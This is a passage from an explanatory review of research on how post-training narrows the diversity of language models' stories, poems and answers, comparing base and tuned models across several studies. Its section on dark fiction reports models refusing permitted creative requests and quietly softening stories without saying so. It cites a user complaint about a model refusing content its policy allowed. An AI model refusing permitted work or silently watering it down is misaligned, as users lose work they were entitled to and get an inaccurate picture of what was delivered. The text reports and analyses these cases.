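The developers of one of the RL-Zero models rewarded the base model only for following precise instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. Earlier studies could only observe this objective mixed with others. If obedience itself makes writing conventional, the effect should show up in this model.

It doesn't show up in the stories. The average distance between two stories was 0.546, against 0.540 for the base model, and the effective number of different stories among sixteen was 7.0, against 6.9. The model also became more obedient. On the instruction-following test IFEval, its first answer met every requirement 60 per cent of the time, up from 45. Its answers on this test also became more varied, even when Karouzos and colleagues counted only the ones that complied.

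The model kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity on average across all 15 tasks, but individual tasks showed large changes in both directions. On Alpaca, a set of general requests, diversity fell by almost half, and an AI judge preferred the base model's answers about two-thirds of the time. Diversity doubled on the task of predicting a program's output. Without that task, the average would be about 93 per cent, the same as for the RL-Zero models as a group.

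This is the best evidence so far that a reward for following instructions need not make a model's fiction less varied. But the RL-Zero model learned only a narrow kind of obedience, and only partly. The finished Instruct model met every requirement 82 per cent of the time, and the RL-Zero model got less than half of the way to that rate. Keeping to a word limit is also a much narrower task than doing what a reader wants, which is closer to what InstructGPT's raters were asked to judge. And the base model had already seen some instruction data and written reasoning, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included in the last part of its pretraining.

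The kind of reward did matter elsewhere. The model trained only on code rewards kept 88 per cent of the base model's diversity on average. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a more specific reward narrows a model more, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, while many different texts can satisfy an instruction about format.

### Better stories that resemble each other

The base model varied most in creative writing, which was also the task where the trained models gained the most in quality. Karouzos and colleagues used prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas and stories from Reddit. GPT-4.1-mini compared each model's stories with the base model's, in both orders, to cancel any preference for whichever story came first.

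| Model | Average distance between stories | Effective number among 16 | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | – |
| Think after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Finished Think | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Finished Instruct | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

SFT caused most of the loss of variety and nearly all of the improvement in writing quality. The later stages removed a little more variety and raised the win rate by a few points at most, although a win rate already near 100 has little room to rise. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but wrote no better than the base model. Their training didn't reward good stories, so these results show that reinforcement learning on other subjects can leave fiction almost unchanged, but not that a model can have both variety and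 quality.

The win rates call for some caution because the judge compares two stories at a time, so it can't penalise a model for writing nearly the same story sixteen times. It may also favour the style of related models, and GPT-4.1 supplied some of the Instruct model's training answers. That can't be the main reason for the result, because the Think model did equally well with training answers from other companies' models. But base models often drift off topic or repeat themselves, and a win over such text is weak evidence of originality. In West and Potts's poetry contest, people liked the base model's poems least but still found them the most original.

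Post-training made the wording of the stories more varied but their meaning less so. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, probably because the base model often repeated its own phrases, as davinci did at a low temperature. The trained models wrote fluent prose with a wide vocabulary but told similar stories, so anyone who measured only vocabulary would conclude that post-training had made the fiction more diverse.

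Embedding distance also has limits, because a model can score well on it and still build its stories the same way each time. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall, and found that both patterns became less varied even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Researchers who studied stories by the larger Olmo models, with 32 billion parameters, also found that post-training reduced variation within each story.

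Answers to questions about contested topics lost even more variety than the stories did. On PRISM, one set of these questions, both finished assistants kept only 22 per cent of the base model's diversity. The Think model's answers still contradicted each other fairly often, and more often than the Instruct model's. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different points of view or just inconsistency.

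### Lost errors and lost good answers

Some of the missing variety consisted of mistakes, which nobody needs. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much on six tasks where a program can check the answers. If $D_a$ is the average distance over all 16 answers and $D_c$ is the distance over only the correct ones, the share of the loss that remains when errors are left out is

$$\frac{D_c^{\mathrm{base}} - D_c^{\mathrm{trained}}}{D_a^{\mathrm{base}} - D_a^{\mathrm{trained}}}$$

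For school mathematics, the distance over all answers fell by 0.094, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the finished Instruct model. Over correct answers alone, it fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074. About 65 per cent of the drop therefore came from losing different correct answers, and the rest from losing errors.

The share of real narrowing depends heavily on the task. Karouzos and colleagues put it at 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics and 83 per cent for IFEval, but below 10 per cent for HumanEval, a programming test. They give 38 per cent for MBPP, a second programming test, though the distances they report for the two finished assistants imply more than 60 per cent. The calculation can use only prompts that a model answered correctly at least twice. A weak model has fewer of these, so the two models' figures may come from different prompts.

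Variety also helped the base model in mathematics when its answers were pooled. Its first answer was right 56 per cent of the time, but the most common of its 16 answers was right 80 per cent of the time, because its errors were scattered and its correct answers agreed. The same vote raised the more uniform Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 93.4 per cent, so variety narrowed the gap between the two models but didn't close it. Every model, including the base model, solved at least 94 per cent of the problems in at least one of its 16 attempts, which suggests that training had mostly made the model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve.

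No such split exists for stories. The closest comparison is IFEval, where the instructions leave much of the content open. Most of the variety lost there was among answers that did what the user asked. This suggests that stories lost good versions too, but IFEval is a different kind of task.

### Counting only the good outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) raise the main objection to the complaint that post-training reduces variety. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, they argue that diversity among bad outputs has little practical value, so a fair measure should count only the good ones. By this measure, which they call *effective semantic diversity*, they found that aligned models are more diverse than base models.

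They began with programs, because a computer can check both quality and meaning. They rewrote 108 programming problems so that each described only the input, not what to do with it. For each problem, a model wrote 32 functions that could do anything with that input. A function counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two functions counted as the same if they always returned the same results, even if their code differed.

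Shypula and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and assistants built from them, including Tülu 2 and Tülu 3. Every kind of post-training increased the number of different valid programs, and preference-tuned models produced more of them than SFT models. The preference-tuned models repeated themselves more among their valid programs, but far more of their programs were valid, which outweighed the repetition. The bar for validity was low, since a function could pass without doing anything useful.

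Stories required a softer measure. GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair was

$$d(g_j, g_k) = V(g_j)\; V(g_k)\; \big(1 - \mathrm{Sim}(g_j, g_k)\big)$$

where $V$ is quality. Two excellent stories rated 0.9 with a similarity of 0.8 score 0.162. Two mediocre stories rated 0.52 with a similarity of only 0.4 also score 0.162. The formula thus sets an exchange rate between quality and difference, and a reader might reasonably prefer another one.

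Shypula and colleagues report that preference-tuned models also did better than SFT models on stories, but the scores of individual models are less consistent. The table shows the scores, from 0 to 100, for Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 on 100 story prompts that contained no examples.

| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 8B | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
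| Tülu after SFT, 8B | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tülu after DPO, 8B | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Finished Tülu, 8B | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Base, 70B | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| Tülu after SFT, 70B | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| Tülu after DPO, 70B | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Finished Tülu, 70B | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |

For the small model, SFT doubled effective diversity and the later stages left it about the same. For the large model, SFT raised it, but the later stages lowered it below the base model's level. Shypula and colleagues also tried two prompts that included examples. Across the two sizes and three prompts, the finished Tülu model scored higher than its SFT version in three of six comparisons, which is no better than chance. Meta's Llama 3.1 assistants scored below their base models in all six.

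The objection is therefore partly right. A small base model's stories differ from each other largely because many of them are bad, and some post-training gives a user more stories that are both good and different from each other for the same number of attempts. But the objection doesn't show that preference training adds to this gain for fiction. In Tülu 3, DPO made the stories better but much more alike, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

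Which measure matters more depends on how easily someone can discard bad drafts. A person who reads every draft should care about the number of good, different stories per attempt, which is what Shypula and colleagues count. An editor who can easily discard the failures should care more about how much the remaining stories differ, and models with less preference training do better on that measure. Either way, the result depends on how an AI judge rates quality. In a follow-up test, the judge used six criteria for stories, including spelling, plot logic and relevance to the prompt, and only one concerned originality.

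### Restoring variety without retraining

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing how people use a finished model. Their evidence comes from one kind of change, which was making the Think models skip their written reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each answer. If reasoning first made the answers alike, skipping it should have made them more varied.

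The paper's figures show a large recovery of variety in summaries without the reasoning, although the paper reports no recovery on any task. The average distance for summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also more than doubled for one set of news articles. But the summaries got much worse, so much of the recovered variety may have been error. The judge preferred the Think model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 38 per cent of the time with the reasoning and 12.5 per cent without it. For stories, the distance rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, with a small fall in the win rate, and for mathematics it barely changed.

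This supports the narrower conclusion that switching off a model's reasoning is a poor way to get varied work from it, but doesn't rule out other methods. Karouzos and colleagues did not try Verbalized Sampling, in which a model is asked for several answers with their probabilities, and which had brought back much of the variety in Tülu 3's poems. They also did not test whether a higher temperature would help the trained models. They ran all 13 models at 0.6 and tried only the base model at a second setting, where its diversity was somewhat higher. These runs show that the low temperature did not create the gap, but not how much of the gap a higher temperature could close.

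Developers can also restore variety after training. A model processes text in successive steps called layers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that puts the base model's parameters back into selected layers of a post-trained model and leaves the other layers unchanged. The resulting models recovered much of the base model's variety, and the quality of their answers stayed high.

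## Stories and poems that repeat across models

In 2024, Hamilton found recurring names in gpt-3.5-turbo's stories, which may have been one company's mistake. Two years later, for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Sil Hamilton and David Mimno tested models from four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. They gave each model five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of the same eleven words.

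### Elias, Mara and the lighthouse

To find these words, Hamilton and Mimno used a small model to pick out the characters' first names, the settings and the occupations in every story. They used a statistical procedure to select the few words that covered the most stories. The list has three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one place, the lighthouse. Just over half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

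The combined figure makes the models look more alike than they are, because each used a different name most often. Gemini used "Elias" about 10,750 times per million words and Claude about 9 times. GPT's most common name was "Mara" and Olmo's was "Elara". All four wrote about lighthouses, though Claude used the word nearly seven times as often as GPT.

To find where the words came from, Hamilton and Mimno then counted them in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and in the public training data of Olmo 3. They also trained a classifier to identify the fiction in that data. In a test, about a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were not fiction, so the last two columns of the table are approximate. The figures are uses per million words.

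| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Novels and web fiction can't explain the models' habits. "Elara" is about ninety times as common in the post-training fiction as in the pretraining fiction, so the name probably comes from post-training. But "lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training fiction, and "keeper" is less common, so post-training is a better explanation for the names than for the setting.

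Within the post-training data, at least one of the eleven words appeared in 3.0 per cent of the stories for SFT, 8.0 per cent of those for DPO and 10.9 per cent of those for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno point to preference data that all current developers have probably used, but the evidence is incomplete. The SFT data are so much larger that they still contain 2,092 stories with at least one of the words, compared with 548 in the DPO data. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers mention Elara just as often, DPO would do little to make the model use the name more often. They also tested only finished models, so they can't tell after which training stage the lighthouses appeared.

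### How a few stories can have a large effect

Fewer than 4 per cent of Olmo 3's post-training stories contain any of the eleven words. A model that imitated all of those stories would use them about as often.

Preference training can produce a much larger share. At its optimum, the share depends on $\beta$ and on how much better an answer scores than its rivals, not on how many examples taught the model that preference. On Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, about one human story in a thousand mentions a lighthouse. Suppose a reference model does the same, and raters prefer a lighthouse story to the alternative two times out of three. The gap in score is then the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the odds of a lighthouse by

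$$e^{0.69/0.1} \approx 1{,}000$$

which raises them from 1 in 1,000 to about even. A few hundred comparisons might be enough to teach a reward model a preference of that size.

It is less clear why raters would have such a preference. Typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar text, doesn't explain it well, because a name like Elara is almost absent from the text that base models learn from. The bias could have contributed to the preference only after SFT had made the name common.

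Plain imitation may also explain more than one would infer from the 4 per cent figure. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about cartoons, games and Japanese media, which users presumably asked for in some detail. If only a few hundred stories answer a bare "Write a story", and half of those have a lighthouse, a model that imitated them faithfully would put a lighthouse in half of its own answers to that request. Hamilton and Mimno give the rate for each training stage and each source dataset, but not for bare requests like this.

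Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but have not tested, that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which many of the post-training stories contain. If a model avoided nine-tenths of the stories in its data but kept all those with the eleven words, the share of stories with those words would rise from 4 to 40 per cent. The real increase would be smaller, because some of the stories with those words are also fan fiction or toilet humour.

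### What post-training changes within a story

Stories can resemble each other without sharing the same words. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes 100 continuations that GPT-4 wrote for Franz Kafka's short story *Give It Up*. The word "bakery" kept appearing, and so did plot elements that a word count would miss.

To learn whether post-training causes such sameness, researchers have to compare post-trained models with a base model, as Li, Zhu and colleagues did in *Narrative Flattening* (2026). They used the 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model and the versions its developers saved after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each model continued the openings of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers had produced in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish fiction. They cut each story at four points, collected five continuations per cut, and compared them with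 what the author had written.

They measured thematic movement by turning each sentence into an embedding, calculating the distance from each sentence to the next, and dividing the standard deviation of these distances by their average. Distances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a result of 0, while distances of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 have the same average but give about 0.87. A high value means that a story stays on one subject for a while and then changes abruptly. Real values are around 0.1.

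Li and colleagues used a classifier to give every sentence one of 28 emotion labels. They combined anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust into "conflict", and surprise, curiosity, confusion and realisation into "surprise and curiosity". To compare style, they used embeddings from a network trained to ignore content, and measured how much the average style varied from one continuation to another.

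The prompts also differed. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the trained models received an instruction to continue it in the same style, inside a chat template. Li and colleagues therefore ran the base model again with the instruction added as plain text. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

| Writer | Unevenness of thematic movement | Conflict, surprise and curiosity (% of sentences) | Neutral (% of sentences) | Variation in style (people = 1) |
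|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.101 | 41.0 | 28.7 | 1.00 |
| Base, opening only | 0.093 | 79.0 | 13.3 | 3.02 |
| Base with instruction | 0.100 | 68.9 | 18.8 | 0.70 |
| SFT | 0.086 | 36.5 | 35.0 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.079 | 22.0 | 43.1 | 0.34 |
| RLVR | 0.079 | 20.7 | 45.1 | 0.37 |

When given only the opening, the base model moved between subjects more evenly than the human authors. On the full set of *New Yorker* stories, its unevenness was 8 per cent below theirs, compared with 15 per cent after SFT and 22 per cent after DPO and RLVR. With the instruction, however, the base model almost matched the human authors, and on the other two collections it was close to the human level with either prompt. Pretraining and the wording of the prompt are therefore unlikely to explain the lower values after SFT and DPO.

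The final model's fiction moved in more regular steps than the human stories, although its average jump was slightly larger. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation, the unevenness of the human text fell by 0.023, but that of the final model's text fell by only 0.005. About a fifth of the human unevenness thus depends on sentence order, compared with about 6 per cent of the final model's.

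The base model used far more conflict and surprise than people do. SFT brought the total close to the human level, and DPO then cut it to about half that level. The main losses were in anger and surprise, which drive many plots. Fear and sadness each ended up slightly more common than in the human stories.

The prompt matters most for style. Adding the instruction cut the base model's variation in style from 3.02 to 0.70, which is more than nine-tenths of the difference between the base model without the instruction and the SFT model. Comparing only those two would therefore greatly overstate the effect of training. Comparing the SFT and DPO models is fairer because both received the same prompt. Across five continuations of the same opening, variation in style fell to 83 per cent of the base model's after SFT and to 37 per cent after DPO.

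In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models, SFT removed most of the variety in what stories were about. In this larger model, DPO removed most of the variety in style and much of the conflict and surprise. The models and training data differ, but which stage narrows fiction most may also depend on the property researchers measure.

### Flattening or editing?

Post-training might simply improve the base model's drafts, as an editor does by removing excess emotion and erratic prose. Li and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because the final model ended up farther below human levels of emotion than the base model had started above them. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only by a small margin. The final model had 16.4 percentage points more neutral sentences than human writing, and the base model had 15.5 fewer. On conflict, the base model was 27 points above the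 human level and the final model was only 12 points below it.

Their other reason is better. The final model's continuations differed most in emotion and style from *The New Yorker*, the collection that professional editors worked on. The share of conflict, surprise and curiosity was 20 points below the human level there, compared with 6 or 7 points for the other two collections.

The base model is also a doubtful standard for comparison. Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, and the base model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the originals. This suggests that many continuations were rambling or broken, which would inflate their variation in style and could also distort the emotion labels.

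The trained models also failed to follow the prompt, which told them to keep the tone, style and voice of the opening. Their continuations sounded much the same whichever collection the opening came from. The share of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed by up to 17.8 points between collections in the human stories, but by 3.3 points in the final model's continuations. The largest difference in style between collections, on a measure where 0 means identical distributions, fell from 0.61 to 0.01. Following this instruction more closely would have produced more variety, so the loss is hard to attribute to obedience.

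Post-training had a milder effect on emotion in other model families. In the *New Yorker* continuations, the share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 67.6 to 38.9 per cent in Qwen2.5, from 68.4 to 35.3 in Llama 3.1 and from 55.1 to 32.8 in Gemma 3. All three tuned models ended closer than their base models to the human share of 41 per cent. Thematic movement became more even in every family. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers to judge the continuations, so the results show a loss of variation but not whether readers would find the stories worse.

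### A million poems

*Narrative Flattening* offers some evidence about causes because it includes a base model. Hamilton and Mimno tested only finished models, as did Matthews and Hamilton (2026) in *Language Models are Lazy Poets* and Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Hivemind*. These three studies show how much models repeat themselves and one another, but they can't show whether post-training is responsible.

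Matthews and Hamilton combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects. Nineteen models each wrote a prompt for every combination, so the results wouldn't depend on one person's wording. Sixteen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then each wrote a poem for every prompt, about 1.13 million poems in total.

Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model used it in 65 per cent. Some words and phrases were typical of one model family. "Plea" appeared in 26 to 53 per cent of the Gemma models' poems but in no more than 2 per cent of any other model's. Ministral models began one poem in six with "In twilight's hush". Models from different companies also produced nearly identical lines. Given the same request for a haiku about prison, an Olmo model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine".

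To measure repetition more generally, Matthews and Hamilton took pairs of poems in the same form on the same subject, and divided the number of distinct content words the two poems shared by the number that appeared in either. Haiku overlapped most, averaging 0.159, and couplets least, averaging 0.082. Two poems by the same model overlapped more than two poems by different models, so asking several models for a poem would produce somewhat more varied vocabulary than asking one model repeatedly.

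The models' poems reused a small set of words more heavily than published poems did. For each model, Matthews and Hamilton ranked all the content words by the number of poems that used them. The most common 1 per cent of words accounted for between 46.3 and 61.5 per cent of all uses, counting each word once per poem, compared with 24.9 per cent in 1,442 published poems from the Poetry Foundation. The most common 1 per cent of rhyming pairs accounted for 30.7 to 49.8 per cent of uses in the models' poems and 11.9 per cent in the published ones.

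The comparison exaggerates the gap, because each model wrote almost fifty times as many poems as the human collection contains. Larger collections include more rare words, so the top 1 per cent of their vocabulary contains more words and usually accounts for a larger share of the text. The top 1 per cent is 100 words in a vocabulary of 10,000, and 400 in one of 40,000. Matthews and Hamilton call the human figure approximate and note that published poets are probably far above average. A fairer test would draw 1,442 poems from each model, with the same mix of forms and subjects.

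The models also had a large vocabulary that they rarely used. Each one rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, counting only rhymes no more than two lines apart. A few dozen poems would not reveal this, and Matthews and Hamilton at first doubted that the models could rhyme properly. They conclude that the models have a wide range but seldom use it. This agrees with the evidence that Verbalized Sampling gets a model to produce poems it rarely writes when asked for just one.

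A rare word isn't necessarily an imaginative one, though. Some of the words that only one model family used were fragments such as "eting", left over when a model split "fleeting" with a hyphen. Many of the words that only Ministral used were French. Qwen wrote "unrelentless" in 20 poems, presumably meaning "unrelenting". The thousands of rhymes are better evidence of unused ability, but Matthews and Hamilton did not judge whether any of the poems were good.

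### Metaphors for time

Jiang and colleagues studied a wider range of requests. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations, 58 per cent of which asked for creative writing. For 100 of the queries, they gathered 50 answers from each of more than 70 models, and they reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

Models repeated both themselves and each other. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also shared whole phrases in their advertisements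 for a phone case.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw a large group in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to identify the metaphors in the text of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models. Rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent, thieves in 4.5 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent, so the weaver group was largely a product of the plotting method. The corrected results look even more concentrated, with one dominant image and many rare ones, much like the vocabulary of the poems.

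Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated queries, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score much higher because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The models still repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

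Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The comparison of time to a river is at least as old as Heraclitus, and people might choose it almost as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that most of their human participants had submitted text from a language model. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so it shows more repetition than most of them.

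Changing the prompt's wording reduced repetition somewhat. When models were told to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

### Stories by models and by people

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared models' stories with people's, which the metaphor studies did not do. Thennal and Hatzel chose 44 prompts from WritingPrompts and pairs of 200- to 300-word stories that people had posted in reply. The writers in each pair had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so they had little chance to copy. Ten models then wrote stories for the same prompts.

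Thennal and Hatzel showed annotators one story and asked which of two others had the more similar narrative. When a model wrote the first story and the other two came from a different model and a person, annotators chose the other model's story 91 per cent of the time. For larger comparisons, the researchers used an automatic method that agreed with the annotators on 82 per cent of judgements. When a person wrote the first story and the other two came from another person and a model, the method selected the other person's story only 31 per cent of the time.

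A person's story can resemble a model's story more than it resembles another person's. Thennal and Hatzel explain that this is because the most capable models write something close to an average story. Suppose the average squared distance between people's stories and their centre is $\sigma^2$. The average squared distance between two of those stories picked at random is then $2\sigma^2$, twice as large. A model that always wrote the average story would therefore match most people's stories more closely than other people's stories do, but its own stories would have no variety.

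Thennal and Hatzel also compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. The SFT version repeated itself least, and its stories became more varied as the temperature rose. Temperature had little effect after DPO or reinforcement learning. Thennal and Hatzel left out the base model because it didn't write coherent stories and ignored the word limit, so the comparison can show what the later stages add but not what post-training does as a whole.

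In another test, each model saw all the earlier models' stories for a prompt and had to write one as different from them as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories still resembled each other far more than they resembled stories written by people.

### Rewards when readers disagree

Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination from other models' text as possible reasons why models converge, without claiming to know the cause. They tested one part of the training process, the automatic scores used to teach a model which answers are good.

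Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. Ordinary preference datasets have too few judgements per item to show whether readers disagree. They then compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 models' estimates of how probable each answer was. The scores tracked human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed.

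Any imperfect judge would do worse on answers of similar quality. Suppose a reward model's score is the true average rating plus a random error, and the two vary equally. The correlation between score and rating is then 0.71. Among answers whose true ratings vary half as much, it falls to 0.45, although the reward model hasn't changed. The drop that Jiang and colleagues found is therefore not evidence that reward models are especially bad at judging open-ended writing.

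The drop still matters for training. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that when $\beta$ is small, an accidental difference in score between two equally good answers can lead a model to give only one of them.

Averaging ratings causes a separate problem because it hides disagreement among readers. A poem that half its readers rate 5 and the other half rate 1 has an average of 3, the same as a poem that everyone rates 3. Even a reward model that predicted average ratings perfectly would give the two poems the same score, so training on its scores would not favor the one that some readers loved.

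## Dark fiction and harmlessness training

Some stories divide readers because they are cruel or hopeless. Averaged ratings do little to reward such stories, and harmlessness training may penalise them outright.

Suppose a user asks for a story in which a soldier takes part in a massacre and feels nothing. The model might refuse, or it might write the story but soften it, so that the soldier hesitates, spares a child and is later haunted by guilt. Softening is harder to notice than refusal because the user still gets a complete and competent story. Harmlessness training might also affect writing that has nothing to do with violence, such as a story about a bakery. Only this wider effect would support the claim that harmlessness training makes models less creative in general.

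### What the companies allow in fiction

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document about how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model should not write erotica, depict illegal or non-consensual sex, or describe extreme gore, "except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where such content is appropriate. A request for a story doesn't by itself create an artistic context. In one example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and OpenAI wants the model to decline the explicit part and write a story full of sexual tension.

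Sexual content involving minors is the only content that OpenAI bans in every circumstance, including fiction. If a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher, the model must refuse, but it may offer a story about the psychological and legal consequences, without sexual detail.

Two other rules could matter more to a serious novelist. OpenAI allows hateful content in critical, analytical or educational contexts, and discussion of violent extremism in contexts such as news, history and education. Neither rule mentions art, and both require an objective point of view. A novel narrated by a convinced fascist doesn't have one, so a model that applied these rules literally might refuse to write it or make the narrator unconvincing.

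OpenAI also wants its models to be creative, which includes "not always going for the safest or most predictable option". But it ranks its rules by authority, and the one on creativity is a guideline, the lowest of five levels. The rule on erotica and gore is three levels higher, so it should take precedence if the two conflict. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, and list no change to the rule on erotica and gore.

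Anthropic has a similar document for its own models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Businesses that build products on Claude can have it depict violence in fiction, but Claude can still hold back if the user seems to be a minor or if the text would incite or promote violence. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to write highly discriminatory jokes, or to play a controversial figure in a way that could be hurtful and embarrass the company. A satirist might object to that last rule, since it protects Anthropic's reputation as well as other people.

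Anthropic also considers it a fault for Claude to refuse to engage with fiction, or to help with "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why". Claude may leave something out, but it should make that clear.

These documents describe what the companies intend, and their models may behave differently. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a user complained that ChatGPT had said it would never write explicit content again, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced in October 2025 that adult users would be allowed erotica. This is weak evidence, because a model may be wrong about its own rules, and one complaint can't show how often models refuse.

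### The argument about lost material

In June 2026 the developer xlr8harder argued, without giving data, that safety training removes the material that serious writers draw on. The argument is understandably appealing, since much of great literature depicts cruelty. *Crime and Punishment* follows a man who kills two women with an axe, and in *Macbeth* a murderer stabs a child on stage. A writer who had to avoid cruelty would lose this material. Gentler scenes would suffer too, because a reconciliation means little if the injury before it was trivial.

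Post-training can make a model less likely to write like such books, though it doesn't delete what the model learned from them. To collect harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers mark the more harmful of two replies. A reward model trained on such choices might give violent language a low score whether it appears in a threat or a murder scene. Reinforcement learning would then push the model's fiction towards gentler events.

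The mathematics of RLHF shows when this could spread to unrelated writing. Suppose a developer adds a safety score to a helpfulness score. The ideal model is then

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_{\mathrm{help}}(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\mathrm{safe}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If all stories about a bakery get the same safety score, the last factor cancels out and harmlessness training has no effect on them. But suppose the safety model scores a story in which the bakery goes bankrupt 0.02 lower than one in which the neighbours save it. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) reports that Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models. At that value, the gap multiplies the odds of the happy ending by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, which turns an even split into 88 per cent happy endings. Harmlessness training could therefore narrow ordinary fiction, but only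 if the safety score responds to things unrelated to safety.

Happy endings can have causes other than harmlessness training. The model whose stories all ended at wedding parties had been rewarded for positive sentiment. OpenAI also wants its assistant's personality to be "generally hopeful and positive", though it adds that this doesn't require a cheerful spin. If that personality carries over into stories and softens them, changing the safety data wouldn't remove the effect.

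### Three experiments on Llama 2

The subtitle of Mohammadi's paper, *The Price of Debiasing Language Models*, suggests that models lose creativity because of the effort to make them less biased and toxic. Mohammadi defines creativity as variety in wording and meaning, so the study measures output diversity rather than originality. It compares the base model Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-chat, the assistant Meta made from it, both at a temperature of 1.

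In the first experiment, each model invented 100 customers and wrote each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The table shows how the customers and reviews differed.

| Feature | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | A wide range | Three |
| Myers-Briggs personality types | All 16 | 6 |
| Ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35, mostly 32 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Nearly all female |
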